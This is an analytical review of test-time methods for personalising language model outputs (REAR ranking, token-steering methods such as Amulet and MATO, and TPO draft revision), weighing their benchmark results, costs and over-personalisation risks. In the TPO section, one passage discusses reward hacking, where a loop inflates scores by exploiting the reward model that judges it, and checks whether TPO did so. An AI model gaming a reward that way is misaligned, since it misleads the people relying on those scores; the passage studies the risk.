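With five inserted turns, the tree search scores two and a half times as high as the preference prompt, possibly because the model still responds slightly to the distant preference and a large λ magnifies that response. Even so, five turns of other conversation lower scores far more than REAR raises them, and at 100 turns all the methods nearly always fail. On implicit choices, where guessing would score 25, the tree search's score fell from 78.6 to 42.5 at 100 turns, and the preference prompt's fell from 71.5 to 38.4.

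A lack of good samples may not fully explain the low scores. If each sampled answer had a 13.3% chance of being good on every question with five inserted turns, sixteen samples would include a good answer 90% of the time, but best-of-16 returned one only 30% of the time. Either the good answers were concentrated on a few questions, or the REAR score often failed to rank them first. The paper doesn't report how often the samples included a good answer, which would help distinguish between these explanations.

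Zhang and colleagues also don't report a baseline that uses Zhao and colleagues' one-sentence reminder, so it's unclear how much REAR would add to it. The reminder takes less compute and worked better than more elaborate prompts. On multiple-choice questions about explicit preferences, with about 3,000 tokens of conversation in total, it raised the accuracy of the strongest of six models from 74% to 96% and that of the weakest from 42% to 59%.

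### Other models and scorers

The results carried over to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with λ = 20 and no further tuning. The score for explicit preferences rose from 74.6 with the preference prompt to 78.4 with best-of-16 and 86.4 with the tree search, while self-judging did not improve it. The tree search also raised the score on implicit choices from 76.4 to 82.1 and on Multifaceted Bench from 73.5 to 74.6.

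Zhang and colleagues also compared REAR with Skywork-Reward-Llama-8B, a general reward model similar in size to the main model. REAR did better on three of four tasks in best-of-N sampling. The two scorers performed comparably on PrefEval when the number of samples varied. A model's own probabilities can therefore compete with a separately trained scorer on these tasks, at least when both choose among a small model's answers.

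### Mathematics and images

A developer can use REAR on tasks without a personal preference by writing an instruction to take its place. For mathematics, Zhang and colleagues told the model to act as a rigorous mathematician and double-check its result. They tested whether the wording of this instruction mattered, using best-of-16 on MATH500, a set of 500 problems.

| Text used as the preference | Accuracy |
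|---|---|
| None, greedy decoding | 74.6% |
| Rigorous mathematician, double-check the result | 82.6% |
| Solve the problem step by step | 81.8% |
| Creative fiction writer | 74.8% |

The fiction-writer text brought no benefit, and the researchers conclude that REAR depends on a match between the text and the task. The test only partly supports this, because the text also went into the prompt that produced the 16 answers. The baseline had no such text, so some of the 8-point gain may come from better instructions rather than REAR. A baseline that used each text without selecting among answers would have separated the two effects. The preference weight λ hardly mattered, since accuracy with the detailed text stayed between 82.2% and 82.6% for every λ from 3 to 50.

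With up to 64 samples, REAR also generally did better than majority voting, which picks the most common final answer, on MATH500 and three sets of competition problems.

For images, Zhang and colleagues told Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct to stick to what the picture shows and be open about uncertainty. They tested it on MMHal-Bench, which has 96 questions that check whether a model makes up details about a picture. Best-of-N with REAR reduced the share of answers with invented content from 28.1% (27 answers) to 21.9% (21), while self-judging reduced it to 24.0% (23). REAR's lead over self-judging is therefore only two answers.

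### Choosing the preference weight

For explicit preferences, Zhang and colleagues separately measured how λ affects how well responses follow the preference and how well they answer the question. They scored preference-following by averaging the judge's grades for avoiding violations and for acknowledging the preference, and question-answering by the helpfulness grade. As λ rose, the preference score went up and helpfulness went down.

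Acknowledging the preference counts for half of the preference grade, so part of the rise in that grade could come from answers that simply repeat the preference. The paper doesn't report the two halves separately.

The best overall score requires a balance, and the researchers looked for it by trying four weights:

| Task and method | λ = 3 | λ = 10 | λ = 20 | λ = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit preference, best-of-16 | 71.9 | 72.3 | 74.1 | 71.4 |
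| Explicit preference, tree search | 77.4 | 76.4 | 76.3 | 75.1 |
| Implicit choice, best-of-16 | 76.8 | 77.2 | 78.2 | 77.4 |
| Implicit choice, tree search | 73.8 | 76.2 | 78.6 | 77.4 |
| Implicit preference, best-of-16 | 14.6 | 15.1 | 15.4 | 16.2 |
| Implicit preference, tree search | 14.7 | 17.4 | 19.1 | 18.1 |
| Multifaceted Bench, best-of-16 | 75.4 | 76.0 | 76.3 | 75.3 |
| Multifaceted Bench, tree search | 74.5 | 75.3 | 76.8 | 75.6 |
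| Ping-Pong, best-of-16 | 2.92 | 2.97 | 3.02 | 3.07 |

Most rows peak at λ = 20, but many of the differences are only a point or two and could be noise. The choice of λ matters more on some tasks, such as Multifaceted Bench, where the tree search with λ = 3 scored below the plain preference prompt.

According to the paper, λ = 20 on all benchmarks unless otherwise stated, but four of its main results match sweep results at other values of λ: 3 for the tree search on explicit preferences (77.7 in the main table, 77.4 in the sweep), 50 for best-of-16 on implicit preferences and on Ping-Pong, and 1 for the tree search on Ping-Pong. With λ = 20 throughout, the tree search would score 76.3 on explicit preferences and best-of-16 would score 15.4 on implicit ones, and REAR would still beat the preference prompt on every PrefEval task. On Ping-Pong, best-of-16 would score 3.02, almost the same as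 self-judging. The paper gives no Ping-Pong score for the tree search at λ = 20.

To check that they hadn't fitted λ to the test questions, the researchers chose it again using a fifth of the data and tested it on the rest. They got the same λ as in the main results in seven of eight cases, and in the eighth the test scores differed by only 0.2 points. The check covered PrefEval and Multifaceted Bench but not Ping-Pong.

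The tree search on Ping-Pong used λ = 1, where the score is just the log-probability under the preference prompt, so the small gain doesn't come from splitting the reward. The smallest weight in the best-of-16 sweep is 3, so the experiments don't show how much of REAR's benefit would remain if the system just picked the most probable of the 16 answers.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the tree search can be more sensitive to large weights because it applies the score at every step. That would fit the tree search's results on explicit preferences and role-playing, but on the two implicit tasks it did best with a weight of 20.

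### What the extra computation costs

The researchers measured processing time on explicit preferences, using a machine with eight GPUs.

| Method | Seconds per question | Relative to greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Preference prompt, greedy decoding | 0.20 | 1 |
| REAR best-of-16 | 2.80 | 14 |
| Self-judged best-of-16 | 4.00 | 20 |
| Best-of-16 with external reward model | 4.70 | 23.5 |
| Linear Alignment | 6.19 | 31 |
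| REAR tree search | 9.60 | 48 |
| Amulet | 18.34 | 92 |

REAR needs the least compute of the three best-of-16 scorers because it adds only one pass over each finished answer. The figures for Amulet and Linear Alignment are harder to interpret because both ran on Amulet's code, while the other methods used vLLM, software designed to generate many answers efficiently. Some of the difference may come from the software.

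The times are also the inverse of the number of questions processed per second, so they measure total work more than how long one user would wait. A server with spare capacity can generate 16 answers in parallel, whereas the tree search has to stop and compare candidates at every line.

Zhang and colleagues describe the tree search and best-of-16 as having roughly the same compute budget, but the tree search took 3.4 times as long. In that time, best-of-N could have drawn about 55 answers. If the gain from selection grows in proportion to the expected best score, going from 16 samples to 55 would increase the gain by about 29%. That would raise the explicit-preference score from 74.1 to about 76, close to the tree search's 76.3 at the same λ. This rough estimate assumes that the scorer stays equally reliable among the highest-scoring answers, but it suggests that the tree search may have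 little advantage for the same processing time.

### What the experiments leave out

No people graded the answers, so the experiments don't show whether users would notice the improvement. The models were also small (4 to 8 billion parameters), chosen partly because their moderate scores left room to improve. Selection may help a larger model less if the model already follows preferences like "I dislike games" reliably, or more if it generates better candidates and scores them more accurately.

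The paper has no post-training baseline either. It presents REAR as a way to avoid the compute needed for training, but doesn't compare the two on quality or compute. A system that answers many questions for the same user would need 14 or 48 times the compute for every answer, but would need to be trained only once.

### When a preference should count for less

Another limitation of PrefEval is that following the preference is always right. Suppose the person who dislikes games asks for a birthday present for a nephew who loves them. The preference is then irrelevant, and a fixed λ of 20 could make the answer worse. Researchers call this over-personalisation, and several recent studies have measured it, but none tested REAR.

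Models over-personalise even without extra weight on the preference. *BenchPreS* (2026) tests whether models ignore stored preferences that don't suit the context. The worst model wrongly applied them in 86% of cases. The study concludes that models raise or lower their use of all preferences together, without adapting it to the context. A fixed λ has much the same effect, because it gives the preference the same weight in every context.

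*Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models with user profiles, memories of earlier conversations, or both. With this information, the models brought up more irrelevant personal details, left out more useful options and agreed with users more readily than they did without it. On average, these measures worsened by 46%, 42% and 62%, respectively. The researchers deliberately included memories that were related to the question but didn't help answer it, so ordinary use may cause fewer problems.

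Preferences can also make factual answers less accurate. Okite, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Improving LLM Robustness for Personalized Generation*, added relevant preferences, such as a wish for concise answers, to multiple-choice questions with one correct answer. Of the questions each model had answered correctly without the preference, GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.3-70B got 5% wrong with it, and Mistral-7B got 26% wrong. These percentages count only the answers that got worse, so the net loss of accuracy is smaller if the preference also helped on other questions. A request for brevity, for example, could cut short the reasoning that a hard question needs.

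*When Personalization Misleads* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested how personalization affects people learning from a chatbot, using small language models to simulate the learners. The simulated learners answered correctly 10.5% less often, on average, when the model teaching them had access to their conversation history than when the same model did not. The teachers included Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, which are close to the models in the REAR experiments. Simulated learners may be easier to mislead than people.

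Not every study finds such an effect. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026), users stated wrong opinions about difficult questions with known answers. This made most models less accurate, but for eight of the nine, personal information about the user didn't significantly change how often the model agreed with the wrong opinion.

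These studies compare answers with and without personal information, which is closer to comparing λ = 1 with λ = 0 than to testing λ = 20. *SteerX* (2025) tests excessive weight more directly by shifting a model's internal activations towards a user's style by different amounts. On a writing task, a weak shift made too little use of the preference, while a strong one exaggerated it and made the content less faithful. The drop in helpfulness in the REAR experiments is consistent with this, but helpfulness is not the same as accuracy. The mathematics results can't show whether excessive weight reduces accuracy, because the "preference" there was itself a request for correct work.

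One remedy is to weight the preference separately for each question. Sun and colleagues do this by comparing the model's internal activations with and without the user's history. When a small trained classifier predicts that the history will distort a factual answer, one version of their method removes that difference entirely, much like setting λ to zero for that question. Across several models and ways of personalising them, the method and its variants raised the average of factual and personal accuracy by more than half.

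The model's own judgment may also help. Jang, Jun and Lee (2026), in *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure*, asked models whether each stored preference applied to a request. Gemma-4-31B correctly rejected 99% of the unsuitable preferences on BenchPreS. When it wrote the answer directly, however, those same preferences showed strongly, with an average grade of 9.44 out of 10. Asking it to decide which preferences applied before writing reduced this grade to 1.83, but also reduced the grade for following suitable preferences from 8.23 to 6.81.

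## Steering each token toward the preference

REAR can only choose among text the model has already produced. The same comparison, with and without the preference in the prompt, can instead change the token probabilities as the model writes, making the study group more likely to appear. Several methods do this, and most reduce to the same formula, though their derivations differ.

### A three-token example

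At each step, the system runs the model twice on the text so far, once with the preference in the prompt and once without it. Each possible next token a then gets the weight

π(a | question) · [ π(a | question, preference) / π(a | question) ]^λ

and the system rescales the weights to sum to one before drawing a token. This is classifier-free guidance applied to the preference alone, and λ has the same meaning as in REAR.

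Suppose the model has written "Try studying with" and only three tokens can follow.

| Next token | Without preference (λ = 0) | With preference (λ = 1) | λ = 2 | λ = 3 | λ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| games | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| notes | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| friends | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.55 | 1.00 |

The preference doubles the probability of "friends", so at λ = 3 its weight is 0.1 × 2³ = 0.8. The weights of "games" and "notes" are 0.35 and 0.3, which brings the total to 1.45 and gives "friends" a probability of 0.8 / 1.45 ≈ 0.55. At λ = 20, the value that worked well for ranking, "friends" gets almost all the probability.

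Rare tokens are a danger even at λ = 3. If the preference raised a fourth token's probability from one in a million to one in 10,000, its weight would be 1 and the system would pick it about 41% of the time. The plausibility rule from contrastive decoding would exclude such a token.

Steering also differs from sampling whole answers with probability proportional to the exponential of their REAR scores. Suppose an answer can open in two ways, A and B, which are equally likely with or without the preference. After A, the model suggests a game or a study group with equal probability, again with or without the preference. After B, it suggests the study group 10% of the time without the preference and 50% with it. At λ = 3, steering leaves A and B equally likely, and the study group appears in 74% of answers. Sampling whole answers would make B the usual opening, and the study group would appear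 in 95%. The results differ because steering rescales the weights at every step, which discards how much the preference will affect later tokens.

### What steering costs

Steering takes two runs of the model per token, whatever the value of λ, compared with about 16 for best-of-16. *On-the-fly Preference Alignment via Principle-Guided Decoding* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports 0.073 seconds per token with steering and 0.037 without it for Vicuna-7B, an open chat model.

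Because steering uses a fixed amount of computation, a developer also can't improve the answer by using more. Raising λ changes the distribution but requires no extra computation, and drawing more answers from the steered distribution helps only if a scorer then chooses among them. Like REAR, steering needs access to the model's probabilities, but for every possible next token rather than only the tokens of a finished answer.

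### Linear Alignment, Context Steering, OPAD and SDA

Linear Alignment (Gao et al., 2024) looks for the next-token distribution that most increases future reward without moving too far from the model's own. Because that reward is unknown, the method approximates it as linear near the current distribution. It estimates the direction of improvement from the difference between the model's outputs with and without the preference, then takes one step in that direction. The allowed distance sets the size of the step.

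Zhu and colleagues argue that Linear Alignment needs "subtle" prompts because its linear estimate becomes unreliable when a prompt changes the output a lot. Their method was about even with Linear Alignment on general helpfulness and harmlessness with Vicuna-7B. With stronger instructions, such as to answer like an experienced researcher, it won 36% of comparisons and lost 20%. These results fit their argument but don't test it directly.

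*Context Steering* (He, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) uses the formula from the three-token example. Its values are one lower than λ, so its 0 is the ordinary preference prompt (λ = 1) and its 2 is λ = 3. In a study, 15 people each rated 70 film descriptions for how well each fitted a stated taste. The researchers deliberately mismatched films and tastes, for example by describing *Blade Runner 2049* to someone who likes comedies. Ratings rose with λ between 0 and 4, with a rank correlation of 0.67.

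However, the participants rated only how personalised the descriptions were, not how accurate or useful. At λ = 1, the model warned the comedy fan that the film might not suit them. At the highest setting, it described a supporting actor's delivery as "over-the-top and campy" and presented this as comic relief. On factual multiple-choice questions, accuracy fell by at most 4.6% at λ = 4. From λ = 5, the method typically ran into numerical problems. He et al. also say it is unclear how to control several preferences separately, or how well the method handles long conversations.

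OPAD, the method of Zhu and colleagues, treats the log-ratio as a reward and uses the RLHF formula with the preference prompt as its reference model:

new probability ∝ π(a | question, preference) · exp(reward/β)

The reward, as written, adds the log-ratios of the next token and the one before it. The earlier token's log-ratio is the same for every candidate, so it cancels when the probabilities are rescaled. This leaves the common formula with λ = 1 + 1/β. The researchers used β = 2 (λ = 1.5) for personal preferences and β = 1 (λ = 2) for general ones.

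The paper also tests other values on instructions to write for a particular field, such as business or literature. Nearly identical figures elsewhere in the paper suggest that the comparison was against the preference prompt.

| β | Equivalent λ | OPAD wins | OPAD loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 55.5% | 7.3% |
| 1 | 2 | 57.0% | 18.8% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 39.0% | 48.8% |

Doubling the preference's effect added almost no wins but more than doubled the losses, and at λ = 3 OPAD lost more often than it won. The best weight for steering is therefore far below the 20 that REAR used for ranking.

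OPAD roughly matched best-of-16 on general helpfulness and summarisation, winning two of four comparisons and losing two, with about an eighth of the computation. Best-of-16 was a strong baseline because its reward model had been trained on data for both tasks. OPAD's advantage over the preference prompt shrank as models improved. For the field-specific instructions, OPAD won 56% and lost 8% with Vicuna-7B, but won 40% and lost 13% with the 33-billion-parameter version. On general helpfulness with Llama-3.1-8B, it won 19.5% and lost 16.5%, a difference that could be chance in a sample of 400. Zhu and colleagues warn that following an instruction strictly can make answers formulaic.

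Xia and Deng (2026), in *SDA*, set the weight separately for each question:

1. Write a draft and have GPT-4.1 score it from 1 to 100.
2. Convert the score into a factor a, which is 0 for a perfect draft, 0.46 for a score of 50 and 0.91 for a score of 25.
3. Write the answer again with λ = 1 + k·a, where k is a constant that the developer chooses.
4. At each token, lower the temperature if the instruction changes the distribution a lot.

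With k = 2, a draft that scores 50 gives λ = 1.9. Setting λ from the draft's score avoids exaggerating an instruction that the model already follows, but it requires generating a full extra answer and using a stronger model to score it.

Across eight open models, SDA's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 64 percentage points on helpfulness, 30 on honesty and 12 on harmlessness. The baseline was the same model without the instruction, so these results don't show how much steering adds beyond putting the instruction in the prompt. GPT-4.1 judged the answers, which may favour SDA because it also uses GPT-4.1's scores to decide how strongly to steer. In a test on one model, most of the gain came from changing the token probabilities. Adjusting the temperature added 18 points on helpfulness but lowered harmlessness by 2.

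### Amulet: many small updates per token

Amulet adjusts the next-token distribution repeatedly before it draws each token. Zhang and colleagues treat every token as a separate online learning problem, in which a learner revises a choice over many rounds of feedback. The choice is the next-token distribution, and the feedback comes from the preference prompt.

Let π_base be the distribution without the preference and π₁ the distribution with it. In round t, each token has the utility

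u_t(a) = α · [ log π_t(a) − log π_base(a) ]

This is positive for tokens that are now more likely than they would be without the preference. The next distribution, π_{t+1}, is the π that maximises

Σᵢ [ average of uᵢ under π − c · KL(π ‖ π₁) ] − (1/η) · KL(π ‖ π_t)

where the sum covers all rounds up to t. The first KL term is an anchor that keeps the result close to the preference prompt. The second limits how much the distribution can change in one round. The constants α, c and η set the strength of the utility, the anchor and the step size, and c is the constant that the Amulet paper calls λ.

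Solving this numerically for every token would be slow, but there is an exact solution:

log π_{t+1}(a) = [ η · Σᵢ uᵢ(a) + c·η·t · log π₁(a) + log π_t(a) ] / (c·η·t + 1) + constant

A round therefore requires only simple arithmetic on probabilities the model has already produced. On a single GPU, one round took 101.7 milliseconds per token and 60 rounds took 112.8. Ordinary generation took about 21 milliseconds per token, but unlike Amulet, it ran on optimised software.

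The solution has a consequence that the paper doesn't mention. Every term on the right is a combination of log π₁ and log π_base, so each round produces the common steering formula again with a new λ. Starting from λ₁ = 1, the weight follows

λ_{t+1} = [ α·η·(λ₁ + … + λ_t) + c·η·t + λ_t ] / (c·η·t + 1)

With the paper's settings, α = c = 2 and η = 10, this gives:

| Rounds | 1 | 2 | 5 | 20 | 60 | 100 |
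|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent λ | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 5.6 | 6.1 |

Sixty rounds of Amulet therefore give the same result as applying the Context Steering formula once with λ = 5.6. In the three-token example, "friends" would have a probability of 90%. The extra rounds add no information about what the user wants, because they all use the same two outputs from the model.

With these settings the weight also keeps growing, roughly with the logarithm of the number of rounds. The paper proves that the updates converge, but the proof requires η·(c + 1) to be below 1, and in the experiments it was 30. This may explain why scores rose sharply over the first 20 rounds, usually peaked between 40 and 80, and then fell. Zhang and colleagues suggest that too many rounds overfit the utility, which only approximates the real preference.

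The main experiment tested Amulet in 64 settings, which combined four models, four sets of questions and four preferences (creative, verbose, concise and uplifting). A reward model scored how well the answers followed instructions. Amulet had the highest average score in 75% of settings, Linear Alignment in 20% and the preference prompt in 2%. With Llama-3.1-8B, Amulet came first in every setting, and its average score for creative answers was 0.56, compared with 0.43 for Linear Alignment and 0.34 for the preference prompt. With Qwen2-7B, it came first in 56% of settings, often by a small margin. On four further preferences, including formal and sycophantic, it came first in 58% of settings overall.

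These results seem to conflict with OPAD's, which got worse at λ = 3, possibly because Amulet's preferences were mostly about style and the evaluation rewarded expressing them strongly. When asked for a verbose answer about travel scams, Llama-3.1-8B with Amulet addressed "peripatetic individuals" and used a made-up word, "unwavelmable", to describe the task of safeguarding their information. The answer is verbose, but a traveller might prefer one of the other answers.

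Zhang and colleagues give two conditions for using Amulet. The model must already have the knowledge to answer the question, and adding the preference to the prompt must noticeably change its output. If the model refuses to answer with or without the preference, Amulet has no difference to amplify.

### MATO: a separate reward for each preference

The methods so far treat everything the user wants as one block of text. If someone dislikes games, wants short answers and is new to the subject, a single λ amplifies all three wishes together, and one of them may crowd out the others. Luo, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *MATO*, give each preference its own log-ratio and shift weight towards the preferences that the answer has neglected so far. For each new token, the method works as follows:

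1. Run the model without any preference, with all the preferences together, and with each preference alone.
2. For each preference k, compute a reward R_k by adding up β · log[ π(token | question, preference k) / π(token | question) ] over the text written so far.
3. Set the weight of each preference in proportion to (user's starting weight) · exp(−R_k/τ).
4. Multiply the distribution for all the preferences together by the distributions for the single preferences, each raised to the power of its weight. Rescale the result.
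5. Apply 80 rounds of the Amulet update, with this merged distribution in place of π₁.

Suppose two preferences start with equal weights and have rewards of 2 and 1 so far. With τ = 1, the paper's setting, their weights become 0.27 and 0.73, so the preference with the lower reward has more influence on the next token. A larger τ keeps the weights closer to the ones the user chose.

This assumes that the rewards of different preferences are comparable. Luo and colleagues checked the rewards against grades from two LLM judges. The rewards ranked the preferences as the judges did 66–72% of the time, which is informative but far from exact. A preference the model satisfies anyway, such as correct grammar, hardly changes the probabilities, so its reward stays near zero and the method may treat it as neglected. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that constant differences between the rewards can distort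 the comparison.

The sums also grow with the answer's length, so an early imbalance can dominate the weights for a long time. On 100 questions, giving recent tokens more influence raised the average preference score from 2.76 to 2.88 out of 5 and made the answers slightly shorter.

The Amulet update is much milder in MATO. With the paper's settings (α = 0.5, c = 1 and η = 10), the recursion gives 1.9 after 80 rounds and cannot exceed 2. But step 4 multiplies two full distributions, which sharpens the result. Even if the preferences had no effect, MATO would raise every token's probability to the power of about 2.9 before rescaling, which is the same as lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.34. In the three-token example, the probability of "games" would rise from 0.60 to 0.88. If the competing methods sampled at a higher effective temperature, part of MATO's advantage could come from this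 sharpening.

### How the methods compare with the prompt

Luo and colleagues compared all these methods except SDA on 945 questions from the Multifaceted dataset, each with four randomly assigned preferences. One concerned style, one the user's background knowledge, one how informative the answer should be, and one harmlessness, which in this dataset includes accuracy. GPT-4o graded each answer from 1 to 5 on each preference, and a grade of 3 or more counted as meeting it. The researchers also repeated the grading with Claude Sonnet 4.5. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

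| Method | All four met (GPT-4o) | Average grade (GPT-4o) | All four met (Claude) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preferences in the prompt | 0.34 | 3.36 | 0.21 |
| Preference prompt | 0.66 | 3.97 | 0.42 |
| Linear Alignment | 0.64 | 3.87 | 0.35 |
| Context Steering | 0.52 | 3.52 | 0.27 |
| Amulet | 0.32 | 2.92 | 0.16 |
| OPAD | 0.68 | 4.03 | 0.39 |
| MATO | 0.73 | 4.08 | 0.42 |

Writing the preferences into the prompt almost doubled the share of answers that met all four of them, and the best steering method added only 7 percentage points more. Three of the five steering methods did worse than prompting, and Amulet did slightly worse than leaving the preferences out.

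MATO's lead over the prompt also depends on the judge. Under GPT-4o, its 7-point lead is unlikely to be chance, given about 945 answers per method. Under Claude, the two methods tied on the share of answers that met all four preferences, and MATO's average grade was only 0.06 higher. With Qwen3-8B, though, MATO led under both judges, 0.75 to 0.70 with GPT-4o and 0.51 to 0.47 with Claude.

Luo and colleagues attribute Amulet's result to the fact that it was designed for a single preference. They put all four preferences into one prompt for the competing methods, and they argue that a single direction of improvement conflicts with several goals. This is plausible, but OPAD also amplifies one combined prompt, and it did slightly better than the prompt alone under GPT-4o. Another possible explanation is that Amulet steers too hard. If the researchers kept its original settings, its weight was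 about 5.6, compared with 1.5 to 2 for OPAD. Running Amulet with two or three rounds would help show which explanation is right.

Steering can also make an answer serve the original request less well, which GPT-4o graded separately. With Llama-3.1-8B, OPAD's small gain on the preferences came with a considerable loss on this measure, where it scored 3.58 and the preference prompt scored 4.06. MATO scored 4.11.

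The test is less informative about someone whose only stated preference is a dislike of games. With one preference, MATO has nothing to balance, and its prompts for "all preferences" and for the single preference are nearly the same, so its formula reduces to ordinary steering with λ ≈ 1.3 at a temperature of about 0.34. Amulet's own experiments covered this single-preference case, and Amulet did best in them with the same Llama model.

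### Which parts of MATO help, and when

To see what each part contributes, Luo and colleagues removed the shifting weights, the Amulet-style update, or both. They used the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B.

| Version | All four met | Average grade | Average of each answer's lowest grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.27 | 2.99 | 1.87 |
| Without shifting weights | 0.26 | 2.88 | 1.80 |
| Without the Amulet-style update | 0.24 | 2.83 | 1.83 |
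| Without either | 0.21 | 2.73 | 1.62 |

Both parts seem to help, but the individual differences are small. The shifting weights matter most for the preference that the answer serves worst, as intended. According to the paper, the ablation used a subset of the questions, yet the full method's figures are identical to those for the whole dataset. If the researchers copied them from the whole-dataset results, the rows may not be directly comparable.

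The number of preferences matters more. In another experiment, the researchers gave each question between 2 and 10 preferences and measured the average grade.

| Preferences | Preference prompt | OPAD | MATO | MATO, seconds per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.31 | 4.33 | 4.33 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 4.15 | 4.28 | 4.30 | 0.24 |
| 6 | 3.51 | 3.65 | 3.88 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 3.10 | 3.15 | 3.36 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 2.97 | 2.99 | 3.15 | 0.56 |

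With two preferences, the three methods perform almost equally well. MATO's lead over the prompt is largest with six, and all the methods do poorly with ten, where some of the randomly chosen preferences probably contradict one another. Luo and colleagues say that the preference prompt may be the better choice for two to four preferences when speed matters. The prompt took 0.06 seconds per token regardless of the number of preferences.

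Running the model's passes in parallel reduced MATO's time to between 0.12 and 0.15 seconds per token. The total computation still grows with the number of preferences, and ten preferences require twelve passes per token.

The benefit persisted with a larger model. With Qwen3-32B and four preferences, the share of answers that met all of them was 0.78 for the prompt, 0.88 for OPAD and 0.90 for MATO. By contrast, Zhu and colleagues found that gains shrank in larger Vicuna models, though their tests used a single instruction. OPAD achieved most of the improvement on Qwen3-32B with only two passes per token.

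## Revising drafts through written feedback

A system can have the model finish a draft, criticise it in words and write a new one. This can produce answers that selection can't, because selection only returns answers the model has already written. If every first draft suggests a game, for example, the model can criticise this and suggest a study group in the next draft. Revision only requires the model to read and write text, so unlike steering, it also works with commercial models whose token probabilities are hidden.

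### Test-Time Preference Optimization

Li, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Preference Optimization*, combine revision with a reward model. Their method, TPO, works as follows:

1. Draw N answers, score them with a reward model and put them all in a pool.
2. Show the language model the highest- and lowest-scoring answers in the pool, labelled "chosen" and "rejected", and ask it to explain their strengths and weaknesses.
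3. Ask the model to turn this critique into instructions for improving the chosen answer.
4. Have the model write N new answers that follow the instructions, then score them and add them to the pool.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for D rounds and return the highest-scoring answer in the pool.

The usual setting is N = 5 and D = 2, which produces 15 answers, two critiques and two sets of instructions. With D = 0, TPO is the same as best-of-N sampling.

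The language model isn't given the scores, so it has to infer why one answer scored higher than the other. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how to get water in the desert. The rejected answer is a single sentence, and the chosen one describes five methods. The critique is that the short answer is oversimplified, and the instructions are to include examples, limitations, tips and sources. The new answer adds examples from several countries and recommends water-efficient appliances, but it cites no sources. It is longer and more detailed, but not obviously more useful to someone who needs water in the desert.

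### The gradient analogy

Developers usually train a neural network by gradient descent:

θ ← θ − α · ∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for the weights, the loss L measures how bad the output is, the gradient ∇L points in the direction in which the loss grows fastest, and α is the step size. TPO takes this vocabulary, and two of its three prompts, from *TextGrad* (2024), a framework for improving text with a language model's feedback. In TPO, the answer takes the place of the weights, the critique is the "textual loss", the instructions are the "textual gradient", and the rewrite is the update.

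The analogy to gradient descent is limited. Exact rules determine a numerical gradient, and a small enough step against it reduces the loss. TPO's instructions are text sampled from the model, so a second sample might differ, and nothing guarantees that following the instructions will raise the score. TPO also has no equivalent of the step size α.

Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, tested the gradient analogy on prompts rather than answers. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet improve a task prompt using feedback on its answers to science, logic and arithmetic questions. If the feedback worked like a gradient, giving the model wrong reference answers should have made the prompt worse, but they found no significant drop in accuracy. Asking for a new prompt in one step also worked about as well as the full chain of critique,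 instructions and rewrite, except in one comparison on logic puzzles. They think the feedback mostly improves general features such as answer format. Their tests could have missed small effects.

In TPO, contrasting a good answer with a bad one seems to help. Li and colleagues tried a version that critiques the best answer without showing a rejected one. This version improved the scores of a model without preference training, but by less than TPO did from the second round onwards. It added little for models that already had preference training.

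### Results with and without preference training

The main experiment used Llama-3.1-70B-SFT, which had supervised fine-tuning but no preference training. The researchers compared it with a version they trained by DPO, using the same reward model as TPO, and with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the developer's post-trained version. On AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, an LLM judge compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model. AlpacaEval 2 also reports a win rate corrected for answer length. All figures are percentages.

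| Model | AlpacaEval 2, raw | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 16.8 | 27.8 | 44.1 | 61.8 |
| DPO | 23.1 | 32.3 | 50.4 | 63.4 |
| Instruct | 34.9 | 36.9 | 59.0 | 66.4 |
| SFT with TPO (N = 5, D = 2) | 40.5 | 33.0 | 69.7 | 71.2 |
| SFT with TPO (N = 20, D = 5) | 55.7 | 37.8 | 77.5 | 71.8 |
| Instruct with TPO (N = 5, D = 2) | 48.5 | 39.1 | 69.5 | 71.6 |

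With TPO, the SFT model beat the DPO model on all four measures. Whether it also beat the Instruct model depends on whether the comparison corrects for answer length. TPO raised the raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by almost 24 points but the length-controlled rate by only 5, which left the SFT model behind Instruct on the latter. The larger setting, which wrote 120 answers to each question, put it 0.9 points ahead. The Arena-Hard figures have no length correction, so they may overstate TPO's benefit.

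The gain in mathematics doesn't depend on a judge. But TPO had 15 attempts and a reward model, while the other models had one attempt, so selection alone may explain some of the gain.

On HH-RLHF, a set of general chat prompts, Li and colleagues evaluated TPO with one of the reward models that had guided it. Reward hacking can inflate scores measured this way, but the answers scored higher when a different reward model guided the loop (0.1) than when the evaluating model did (−0.6). TPO was therefore not just exploiting one reward model's quirks, though both models could share a bias towards long answers.

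### More answers or more rounds

Li and colleagues varied the number of answers per round and the number of rounds on HH-RLHF. Increasing N from 5 to 20 raised the scores until they levelled off, and the first round of revision helped most. Three settings reached about the same score:

| Rounds | Answers per round | Total answers | Generation steps in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 45 | 7 |
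| 3 | 10 | 40 | 10 |
| 4 | 5 | 25 | 13 |

With more rounds of revision, the model can generate fewer answers, but the user waits longer because the model must write the critique, the instructions and the new answers one after another.

The researchers also compared TPO's 15 answers with larger best-of-N samples. GPT-4 favoured TPO in 65.2% of comparisons with best-of-30 and 57.5% with best-of-60. This suggests that revision reaches answers that ordinary sampling rarely produces. However, these are raw win rates, and TPO gains most on that kind of measure.

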